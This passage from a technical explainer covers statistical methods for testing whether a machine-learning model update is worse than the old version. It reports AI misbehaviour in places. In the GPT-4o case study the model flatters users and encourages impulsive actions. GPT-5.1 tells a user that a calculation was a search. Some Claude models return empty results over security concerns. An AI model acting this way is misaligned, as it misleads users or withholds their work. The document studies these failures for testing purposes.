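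With few flips, the exact coin-toss probabilities are more accurate than the formula. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses them below 25 flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which 20 test cases produce eight positive flips and one negative flip. Nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly in 20 of the 512 possible sequences, or 3.9%, so even 20 test cases can be enough to detect a very large gain.

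Most updates bring smaller gains. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula for the number of test inputs:

inputs needed = 7.85 × (share flipped − gain²) / gain².

The share flipped is the total number of positive and negative flips divided by the number of inputs. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. In the running example, the team needs 7.85 × (0.08 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,560 inputs. If the same two-point gain came with no negative flips, 385 would be enough. With 10% positive and 8% negative flips, the team would need about 3,500.

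Many published comparisons fall short of this standard. Kotawala checked neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to resolve. The number rose to six after accounting for how answers to questions on the same subject tend to be right or wrong together. The same caution applies to a team's own test set if many inputs come from one customer or one document.

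Running both versions on the same inputs is still much more efficient than testing each on its own sample. Across 40 pairs of models on another leaderboard, Kotawala found that separate samples would typically need 2.15 times as many inputs.

### A slice that gets worse

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 inputs come from one customer group, and the update causes 30 negative and 10 positive flips among them.

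| | Inputs | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change in accuracy (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer group | 400 | 10 | 30 | −5.0 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 490 | 270 | +2.3 | 64 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | +2.0 | 50 |

The group loses five points of accuracy, but it makes up only 4% of the inputs, so its loss lowers the overall gain from 2.3 points to 2.0. That change would be hard to notice in the average. The loss is clear within the group, because a fair coin would split 40 flips at least this unevenly only 0.2% of the time.

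A team that tests many slices will see some apparent losses by luck. With 20 independent slices and no real change in any, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level can be as high as 64%. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of slices, which gives 0.25% for 20. The customer group in the example just passes this stricter test, with an exact probability of 0.22%.

In small slices, by contrast, a real loss can be hard to detect. If the test set held only 40 inputs from the group, with three negative flips and one positive, the loss would still be five points. But four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. By Kotawala's formula, a team needs about 310 inputs from the slice to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss. For a group that makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 31,000 inputs to include that many.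 A team can test far fewer inputs by drawing extra ones from the group itself and reporting its results separately.

Slices can reveal damage only in the groups someone thought to define. Reading the negative flips can suggest other groups to check. For instance, if many of the 270 new errors outside the customer group involve handwritten forms, the team can collect a fresh sample of handwritten forms and test whether the new version does worse on them. The flips that suggested the slice can't also confirm it, because any large set of errors will contain some pattern by chance.

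### Labelling only the disagreements

Labelling 10,000 inputs is wasteful if the team only wants to compare two versions. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the label doesn't affect the comparison. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a testing method called DISCERN on this fact.

To put this as an equation, let D be 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the loss of accuracy, Δ. Let A be 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. D is always 0 when A is 0, so D = D × A for every input, and therefore

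Δ = average of (D × A), and |Δ| ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the average of A, the disagreement rate. In the running example, the team can find all 500 positive and 300 negative flips by labelling the 800 inputs with different answers. It won't learn the accuracy of either version, because that depends on the other 9,200 as well. But it does learn the NFR, the net gain and everything it needs for McNemar's test.

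The inequality can make even those labels unnecessary. Suppose the team is willing to accept a loss of up to one percentage point, and the versions disagree on 0.4% of inputs. If every one of those disagreements were a negative flip, the loss would still be only 0.4 points. DISCERN uses this as its first stage:

1. Run both versions on unlabelled traffic and calculate an upper limit for the disagreement rate. If the limit is below the tolerance, certify the update without any labels.
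2. Otherwise, choose disagreements at random and label them. Weight each result by one over its chance of selection.
3. After each label, update a confidence interval for Δ. Certify the update once the whole interval is below the tolerance, or raise an alarm once the whole interval is above zero.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval becomes unreliable if the team keeps checking it and stops when the result looks good. DISCERN's interval is wider, so that with 95% probability it contains the true value throughout the test.

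How many labels does this save? Balachandran proves a minimum for any method with the same guarantee. If the tolerance is ε and the permitted chance of a false verdict is δ, the minimum is

ρ² / (4ε²) × ln(1 / 2.4δ)

when the team labels only disagreements, and

ρ / (4ε²) × ln(1 / 2.4δ)

when it labels inputs without first checking where the versions disagree. With 5% disagreement, a 1% tolerance and δ = 5%, these come to about 13 and 265 labels. The ratio is 20 because only one in 20 random inputs is a disagreement, so 265 random labels contain about 13 useful ones.

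These are theoretical minimums, and DISCERN needs far more. Balachandran tested it on 785 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images. At a tolerance of 1%, it certified the update without labels in 56% of 1,672 tests of harmless updates. In the 163 tests where the classifiers disagreed too much to certify the update without labels, it needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the same procedure labelled every input. The number of labels grew by roughly 200 for each percentage point of disagreement, so an update with 5% disagreement would need about 1,000.

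DISCERN also caught most of the harmful updates. In 660 tests, Balachandran deliberately damaged the new version enough to lower accuracy by at least two points, and DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of them. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 tests of updates that did no net harm.

The 56% probably overstates how often a team could do without labels. In most pairs, Balachandran retrained only the last stage of a classifier and left the rest of the network fixed. The typical harmless update then changed at most 0.3% of the answers. Yan and colleagues' two fully trained image classifiers disagreed on 10.4% of images even though they had the same design and training data. With a 1% tolerance, an update like that could not pass the first stage, and the second would require about 2,000 labels.

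An update can also pass DISCERN's test and receive a certificate while causing many new errors. Like any non-inferiority test, which checks that the new version is not worse by more than a set tolerance, DISCERN measures the net change. The running example would pass easily with its gain of two points, despite 300 negative flips. A team can compute a separate interval for each slice, though this takes more labels. With eight slices per test, this method found 89% of the losses that Balachandran had planted in particular slices.

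The guarantee fails if the team chooses what to label after seeing how an answer turned out, for example by starting with inputs that users complained about. It can also fail if traffic changes during the test. In simulations with sudden changes, the 95% interval did not contain a moving average of the loss 15.9% of the time.

The method doesn't work for open-ended answers. Two summaries of the same article hardly ever match word for word, so the versions disagree on nearly every input and skipping the agreements saves almost nothing. If a person or another model scores the summaries, even two identical ones may get different scores, so D may not be zero when the versions agree.

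### Repeating the question

Language models are also harder to compare because they can sample words at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time. If the team asks each version once, there is a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance that the old one is right and the new one wrong, which looks like a negative flip even though accuracy on the question hasn't changed. If both versions are right half the time, the chance is 25%.

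In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two updates of small models, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. For each question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of correct answers by an estimate of that change's random error. The result is the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

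| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen3 got worse at law and better at the rest. Cacioli also ran the two Llama versions once per question with the randomness turned off. This single-run comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of which the ten-sample test classed as noise. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the ten-sample test classed as changed. A model can drop from nine correct answers in ten to six on a question, for example, without its most likely answer changing.

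The table probably still includes a good deal of noise. Cacioli used one estimate of random error for all the questions in an update, which puts the threshold for Llama at two answers in ten. That is strict enough for questions a model nearly always gets right or wrong, but not for questions in between. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by at least two answers in about half of all comparisons.

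Cacioli's own check also suggests that the apparent losses on individual questions may be due to chance. Shuffling the version labels at random produced up to 299 apparent losses for Qwen, more than the 254 in the real data. For Llama, the paper gives two different counts of losses, 206 and 270, and only the larger one exceeds the 229 that shuffling produced. The results for whole subjects are better supported because each combines 500 questions.

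Ten samples from each version are not many for judging one question. If nothing has changed, a standard exact test gives a 14% probability of a gap at least as large as nine correct answers against five, and a 2% probability for nine against three. A team can save effort by asking every question a few times and then repeating only those that seem to have got worse. The confirmation needs to use only the new samples, because a question may have looked worse in the first round just because the old version was lucky or the new one unlucky.

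### Testing behaviour that accuracy doesn't cover

Flip counts compare answers to the inputs in the test set, but a new version can also become more fragile, so that small changes to an input are more likely to change its answer. For example, it might classify "Win a free iPhone now" as spam but let "Win a free smartphone now" through. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that looks for this kind of regression. The tool alters each test input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, so the altered inputs need no new labels. Extra spaces or a typing error shouldn't change whether a film review is positive, for instance, while adding "not" in the right place should reverse it.

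Alteron measures how often each version responds correctly to an altered copy of each input that both versions classify correctly. If the new version's share is lower by more than a set amount, the tool reports a regression. Hossain and colleagues tried ten kinds of alteration on three successive updates of a BERT classifier: retraining, distillation into a smaller network, and storing the weights with less precision. The tool reported 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. All of the regressions involved superficial alterations such as spaces, capital letters and typing errors.

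The clearest case came from MultiNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among 7,513 sentence pairs that both versions got right, the old version still classified 69% correctly after extra spaces were added, while the new version classified only 45% correctly, a difference of about 1,800 pairs.

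Some of that drop may reflect the weakness of the old version, whose accuracy was not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything won't change its answer when extra spaces are added. Alteron also leaves out inputs that the new version gets wrong, so it can't detect ordinary negative flips and can only supplement the flip count.

Programs written by a language model can also get worse in ways that a single correctness score hides. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, have each version write ten programs for every task. They run the programs against tests with known results, scan the code for errors and poor style, and measure its speed and memory use. Here are some of their results for models from 2023 and 2024, on HumanEval+, a variant of the HumanEval programming tasks:

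| Update | Programs that pass their tests (points) | Main regression |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on the language Kotlin | +2.0 | Syntax errors in Python up by 12.9 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | +4.2 | Missing imports or declarations up by 10.7 points |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | +3.5 | Slower programs on 80% of tasks |

In each case, the new version wrote more correct programs but also had a regression that some users would care about. On a more realistic set of 1,140 tasks, however, the share of correct programs fell by 12.2 points with the move to GPT-4o, and missing imports or declarations rose by 51.6 points.

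Abbassi and colleagues also checked whether a language model could replace the tests. They gave GPT-4o-mini the programs from the first row of the table and asked it which ones were correct. It found only 40% of the incorrect programs, and by its judgments the fine-tuned version was three points worse, when it was actually two points better. A team should check such a judge against cases with known answers before using it to compare versions.

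ReCatcher's main weakness is that it reports an average for each kind of error, which can hide newly failed tasks. The tool keeps the result of every run, so a team can still count the tasks whose results changed between versions.

### Searching for side effects nobody listed

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let a language model suggest the differences instead:

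1. Group a large set of prompts by topic and have both versions answer all of them.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the versions differ.
3. Give that description to a second model, along with new answers from the same topic. Without knowing which version wrote each answer, it scores how well the answer fits the description of either version.
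4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The third step guards against differences that sound plausible but aren't real. A language model will describe a difference between any two sets of text, but an invented difference shouldn't help to tell new answers apart.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues compared a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even though the researchers had left out prompts about it. They then examined three real changes to language models.

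The most surprising results came from a version of Llama 3 in which researchers had rewritten ten facts by changing the weights directly. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about the model's attitudes showed almost no difference between the edited model and the original. In longer answers, however, the edited model often digressed into unrelated politics and presented entertainers as political figures with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the edits had concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

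Another model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The method confirmed none of its 135 descriptions on prompts about attitudes and personality, but it confirmed about 10 of 50 on prompts that asked the model to complete texts about real people and other subjects. Most of the confirmed descriptions were that the new version left blanks or got facts wrong. Testing with only the first set of prompts would have suggested that the training had no side effects.

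Each description costs about nine cents to generate and test, so a search over 200 topics costs around $18. A confirmed description shows that the versions differ, but the new one isn't necessarily worse, and the description may combine several differences. A team still has to read the examples, decide which changes matter and write ordinary tests for those. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method examines typical answers, so it can miss rare failures.

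Replaying real conversations makes the search depend less on which prompts a team chooses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. However, OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so a team still has to write test cases for rare and dangerous failures.

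## Deciding whether to release the new version

After counting the flips, a team has to choose between the two versions. It could mistakenly release a harmful update or hold back a good one. The counts come from a sample, so they seldom rule out both mistakes, and the team needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) makes the old version the default. Before looking at the test results, the team sets a tolerance, the largest loss it will accept. It releases the new version only if the results show that any loss is smaller than the tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old version, which needs no test because its difference from itself is zero.

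### Three rules for the same result

Let g be the measured gain in a score such as accuracy (negative for a loss), ε the tolerance, and σ the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in g. A one-sided 95% limit on the true gain lies 1.645σ above or below g. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the new version's true loss is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05, σ is 0.10, and the sampling errors are normally distributed.

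| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing this version |
|---|---|---|
| The point estimate is acceptable | g ≥ −ε | 6.7% |
| No harm was detected | g + 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority was shown | g − 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 0.083% |

Under the second rule, the team releases unless it has proof of harm, so any measured gain above −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145 is enough. Because the true gain is −0.20, more than half of all samples pass. Under the third rule, the measured gain has to exceed −0.05 + 0.1645 = 0.1145, which is more than three standard errors above the true gain.

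The second rule also makes release more likely when the test is less precise. If the team collects only a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles to 0.20 and the chance of release rises to 81%. That chance stays below 1% under the third rule.

A team can easily adopt the second rule by accident. If it ships an update because McNemar's test found no significant loss, it is using the second rule with a tolerance of zero. This is risky for small groups, such as the customer group in the previous section. That group has only 40 test inputs, with three negative flips and one positive, so the measured loss is five points, with a standard error of about five points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of three. With a tolerance of one point, the second rule allows the update and the third blocks it.

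### Requiring every slice to pass

Most teams care about several slices at once. Zhang and colleagues simulated updates in which one slice lost 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02, while all the others gained 0.08. Each slice had 512 test inputs. These are the shares of 20,000 simulated tests that ended with the release of the harmful version:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
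| The point estimate is acceptable | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm was detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority was shown | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The second rule gets worse with more slices because of the usual correction for multiple tests. To avoid false alarms, the team divides 5% by the number of slices, as recommended in the previous section for finding which slices got worse. But the more slices there are, the stronger the evidence the team then needs to block a release.

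A loss of 0.022 is barely over the tolerance, so many teams wouldn't mind releasing that version. The results are more worrying for a version with a loss of 0.04, twice the tolerance. By the same calculation, the second rule would release it about a quarter of the time with one slice and about three quarters of the time with 32.

The third rule needs no correction for the number of slices. If the new version is harmful, at least one slice has lost more than the tolerance. The team can release the version only if that slice passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other slices to pass as well can only lower the chance of release. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it works even if the results in different slices are related.

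But good updates also fail more often. When every slice really gained 0.01, the new version passed the third rule 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 inputs per slice instead of 512, it passed almost every time. So a team that adds slices should expect to label more inputs for each, unless the results in the slices tend to rise and fall together.

Passing in every slice doesn't limit negative flips, because the test, like DISCERN, measures only the net change. To limit new errors, a team can apply the third rule to the NFR and release only if the upper limit on the NFR is below a cap. In the running example, 300 negative flips among 10,000 inputs put the upper limit at about 3.3%, so the update would pass with a cap of 3.5% but fail with a cap of 3%.

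### What proof costs in data

Zhang and colleagues also tried the third rule on real data, a public set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network, continued its training, and proposed a blend of the old and new weights for release. The tolerance was three points for each of the ten digits. The continued training used only the digits 0 to 4 in five runs, to provoke forgetting, and all ten digits in five more. Training on all ten raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the blends from those runs were nearly as accurate. Even so, the old version stayed in place in all ten runs.

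The reason was that the test set held only 35 to 37 images per digit. The researchers used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that assumes only that each score difference lies between −1 and 1. With 36 images, it gives a margin of error of 41 points. A proposal therefore needed a measured gain of about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the old version is already right more than 90% of the time. Just bringing the margin below three points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

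Most of that requirement comes from the bound, which ignores the fact that most answers don't change. A standard large-sample formula gives a more realistic figure. For a new version that is exactly as accurate as the old one, the number of inputs a slice needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

6.2 × disagreement rate / tolerance².

With 8% disagreement and a tolerance of three points, this comes to about 550 inputs. For ten independent slices to have an 80% chance of all passing, each needs about 1,200. Tightening the tolerance to one point multiplies these numbers by nine. The formula is approximate and lacks the strict guarantee of Hoeffding's inequality, but it makes the test practical for many more teams. A team that can't test even this many inputs has to choose a wider tolerance or fewer slices, and it should do so before it sees the results.

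### Switching only to a better model

Earlier work asked for more than non-inferiority. As described in the section on retraining from scratch, extra training data can make a model worse. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, prevent this by keeping the old model until a new one proves better:

1. Split each new batch of labelled data into a training part and a validation part.
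2. Train a new model on all the training data so far.
3. Compare it with the current model on the validation part, using a one-sided version of McNemar's test.
4. Switch only if the new model is significantly better at a chosen level, such as α = 5%. Then add the validation part to the training data.

In each round, the chance of switching to a worse model is at most α. Over n rounds, the chance that accuracy never falls is therefore at least (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 5%, this lower bound is about 60% for 10 rounds and 13% for 40.

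In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Viering and colleagues ran it for 40 rounds on MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, with 25 new labels per round. Ordinary retraining made the classifier worse in 27% of the rounds, and their method did so in less than 1%. The average error rates were about the same (41% against 42%). A third approach, which used the validation data to tune the model's regularisation, had a lower average error of 35%, but it made the classifier worse in 45% of the rounds. A team that never accepts a worse version may therefore end up with a less accurate predictor than a team that sometimes does.

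The method can also fail to replace the current model with a better one when the validation part is small. In McNemar's exact test, five flips that all favour the new model have a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%, if the models are equally accurate. Four have a probability of 6.3%, which isn't significant. In the MNIST experiment, each validation part held 20 images. If the current model gets fewer than five of them wrong, even a perfect new model can't replace it in that round. Viering and colleagues suggest larger validation parts in later rounds.

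*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken with the number of rounds. The procedure replaces the current model only if the new one's average loss on the data so far is lower by more than a certain gap. The gap allows for sampling error and for how much better a model looks on its own training data. With a probability the team chooses, such as 95%, the expected loss on new inputs never rises once the sample size passes some minimum.

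Mhammedi also proves a limit on how much loss this safety can add. The model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the best achievable loss, is at most three times that of ordinary training, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. If the best achievable loss is 5% and ordinary training reaches 6%, the bound allows 8% plus the extra term. The procedure can take up to n times as much computation for n examples, because it trains a model at every sample size. The paper contains no experiments, so how much loss and computation the procedure typically adds remains unknown. The guarantee also applies only to a single run. For the average over many runs, Mhammedi first claimed that the loss never rises, but Olivier Bousquet and collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows a small rise at each step.

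Both methods suit a team whose only reason for updating is higher accuracy. If the new version is cheaper to run, or handles a class that customers asked for, equal accuracy on the old inputs may be enough. Such an update can pass a non-inferiority test, but these methods would lead the team to reject it.

### Many candidates, one test set

All these guarantees assume that the team tests one finished candidate. A team may have dozens, with different seeds, training settings or mixtures of old and new weights. If it tests them all on the same data and releases one that passes, it is more likely to release a harmful version that passed by luck.

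Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Each was tested at the 5% level, and a harmful version passed in 97.5% of the simulations. They describe three remedies:

- Divide 5% by the number of candidates. This lowered the rate of harmful releases to 3.0%.
- Fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at 5%, and stop at the first failure. To release a harmful version, the team would have to reach the first harmful one in the order and see it pass, which happens at most 5% of the time.
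- Choose one candidate on separate development data, then test only that one. The team can search the development data as much as it likes.

The third option is the simplest and usually the best, because the final test keeps its full power. It also applies to the weight averaging described earlier, where a team tries several mixtures on held-out data. The release test then needs fresh data, because the team has already used the held-out data to choose a mixture.

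A repaired candidate also counts as a new one. A team that fixes a slice where the new version failed, then tests again on the same inputs, has begun the search that the remedies are meant to prevent. But fresh labels for every attempt can be expensive. A research project at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to find ways to approve a series of changes with a single benchmark dataset, since collecting a new one for each minor change may be impractical.

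### Small losses that add up

Even with a perfect test, small losses can accumulate if a team compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose a predictor starts at 92% accuracy and the team allows each update to lose up to one point. If ten updates in a row each lose half a point, all ten pass, and accuracy falls to 87%.

| After update | Accuracy | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
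|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 91.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 87.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Every update deserves to pass, since its true loss is below the tolerance. With 8% disagreement, a test set of about 20,000 inputs would give each update an 80% chance of passing. Yet the tenth version makes 500 more errors per 10,000 inputs than the original. If the team compared every candidate with the original instead, a second loss of half a point would bring the total loss to the limit, and the candidate would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

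The problem also occurs in drug trials, where researchers call it bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, explains how it happens. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another shows that drug C is not much worse than B. Nobody has compared C with A or a placebo, so small losses can build up unnoticed. The paper recommends basing the tolerance partly on the trials that originally compared drug A with a placebo.

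Software makes the risk greater because it is easy to update. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers of medical software agree on an update procedure in advance and release new versions without a separate review of each. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such procedures. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version could be up to five points worse on one score if it was better on the other.

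In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Any single change looks like a trade-off, but two in a row make both scores worse. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version. Specificity was nearly the same.

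| Each new version must hold up against | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the last approved one led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original version prevented this, but in the second simulation it meant that later updates could lose earlier gains. Requiring each new version to pass a comparison with every previously approved version worked well in both simulations. That policy also uses stricter tests, which keep the expected number of bad approvals within any 15 periods below 0.2.

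The strict policy is slower to accept real improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the policy that tests each proposal against the last approved version. It also relies on patients staying much the same over time. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, it ended at 63%, while keeping the original version would have given 77%. Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic procedure can control errors indefinitely without delaying good updates, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

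*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) handles changes in the patient population by adding a third option, abstaining from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The procedure uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates and how often it abstains. If the population changes gradually, the average loss stays below the loss for abstaining plus a set margin. But the procedure needs correct labels from every period, and it abstains on a random share of patients rather than on the difficult ones.

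The risk of a wrong verdict accumulates over a series of releases, as losses do. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of approving a harmful version, the chance of at least one such approval can reach 40%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a team can divide its error allowance among releases in advance, for example 0.5% for each of ten. They also suggest limiting total losses, so an update that loses half a point reduces how much later updates may lose.

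### A chatbot that passed its tests

Every rule so far depends on the team having measured the right thing. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

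The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

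Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with experienced internal testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

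The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

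A larger user trial would probably not have helped. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good feedback of the same kind. More data would have reduced the sampling error but not the bias. For the same reason, the update would easily have passed a non-inferiority test on those ratings. The testers' impressions were valuable because they didn't depend on the ratings.

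OpenAI's decision also resembles the "no harm detected" rule, since vague warnings without a measured fault did not stop the release. The company has since said it will block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, and give more weight to its testers' judgment. These changes put more of the burden of proof on the new version, but a vague impression is hard to turn into a rule, and the company will sometimes delay a harmless update.

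### When a provider makes the change

Many teams build products on a model that another company runs. They can't retrain it, but they can decide when to adopt a new release. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, whose grouped test cases appeared in the previous section, propose a release gate with a target for each group. The target might be a pass rate above 95% for database programs and 100% for JSON format. If the new model misses a target, the team reviews the failure and can then adapt its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback.

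Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of seven Claude models to see whether such a gate could work. Some of the changes they found would be hard to call better or worse without knowing the application. When asked for JSON with some of the data missing, Haiku 3.5 still produced it, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the names of the errors they reported, which can break a program that looks for the old names. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed at tasks that involved processing a list.

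The trial produced at most 125 answers per model. The researchers describe it as exploratory and set their thresholds by intuition. So few runs prove very little by the standard of non-inferiority. If a prompt succeeds five times out of five, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is 55%. To show the rate is above 95%, a team would need 59 successes in a row, and no number of runs can show it is 100%.

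The gate also requires an old version to go back to, and a customer may not have one. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4. One of them sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, although the interface had not changed. A customer could not have blocked that change before it took effect. Rerunning the tests on a schedule, even when the provider has announced nothing, would at least help the customer notice such a change sooner.

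## Building a separate rejector

A release test limits only the average harm of an update, so individual new errors still reach users. At the running example's rate of 3%, a service that handles a million inputs a day would make 30,000 new errors daily. A rejector is meant to stop such errors. For each input, it either passes the predictor's answer to the user or sends the input to a fallback, such as a person, the old version or a message that no answer is available.

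Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, write the combination as a function m made from a predictor h and a rejector r:

m(x) = h(x) if r is positive, and no answer otherwise.

Here r is a number that the rejector calculates from the input x and sometimes also from the predictor's output. Two figures describe the result: coverage (the share of inputs that get an answer) and the error rate among those answers.

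For example, a team could withhold the new version's answers on the 2,000 inputs where the old version had low confidence. The new version makes 400 errors on those inputs and 400 on the other 8,000, as shown in the table in the section on case-by-case comparison. Coverage is then 80%, and the error rate among the accepted answers is 5% instead of 8%. But the rejector also withholds 1,600 correct answers and lets through 180 of the 300 negative flips.

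### When withholding an answer pays

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what errors and rejections cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a correct one costs nothing, and passing an input to a person costs $5. If the predictor's answer has a probability p of being correct, using it costs (1 − p) × $50 on average. Rejecting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × error cost > rejection cost, or p < 1 − rejection cost / error cost.

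If a rejection costs $5 and an error costs $50, the system should use an answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. An answer that is 95% likely to be correct has an expected cost of $2.50, so the system should use it. At 80% the expected cost is $10, which is more than the cost of a rejection, so the input should go to a person. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the rule never rejects an input if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

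The rejection cost has to include the cost of the fallback's mistakes. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, a rejection costs $5 + 0.02 × $50 = $6, and the threshold falls to 0.88. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost can also differ between inputs. If a reviewer costs $10 at weekends, the weekend threshold (ignoring the reviewer's mistakes) is 0.80.

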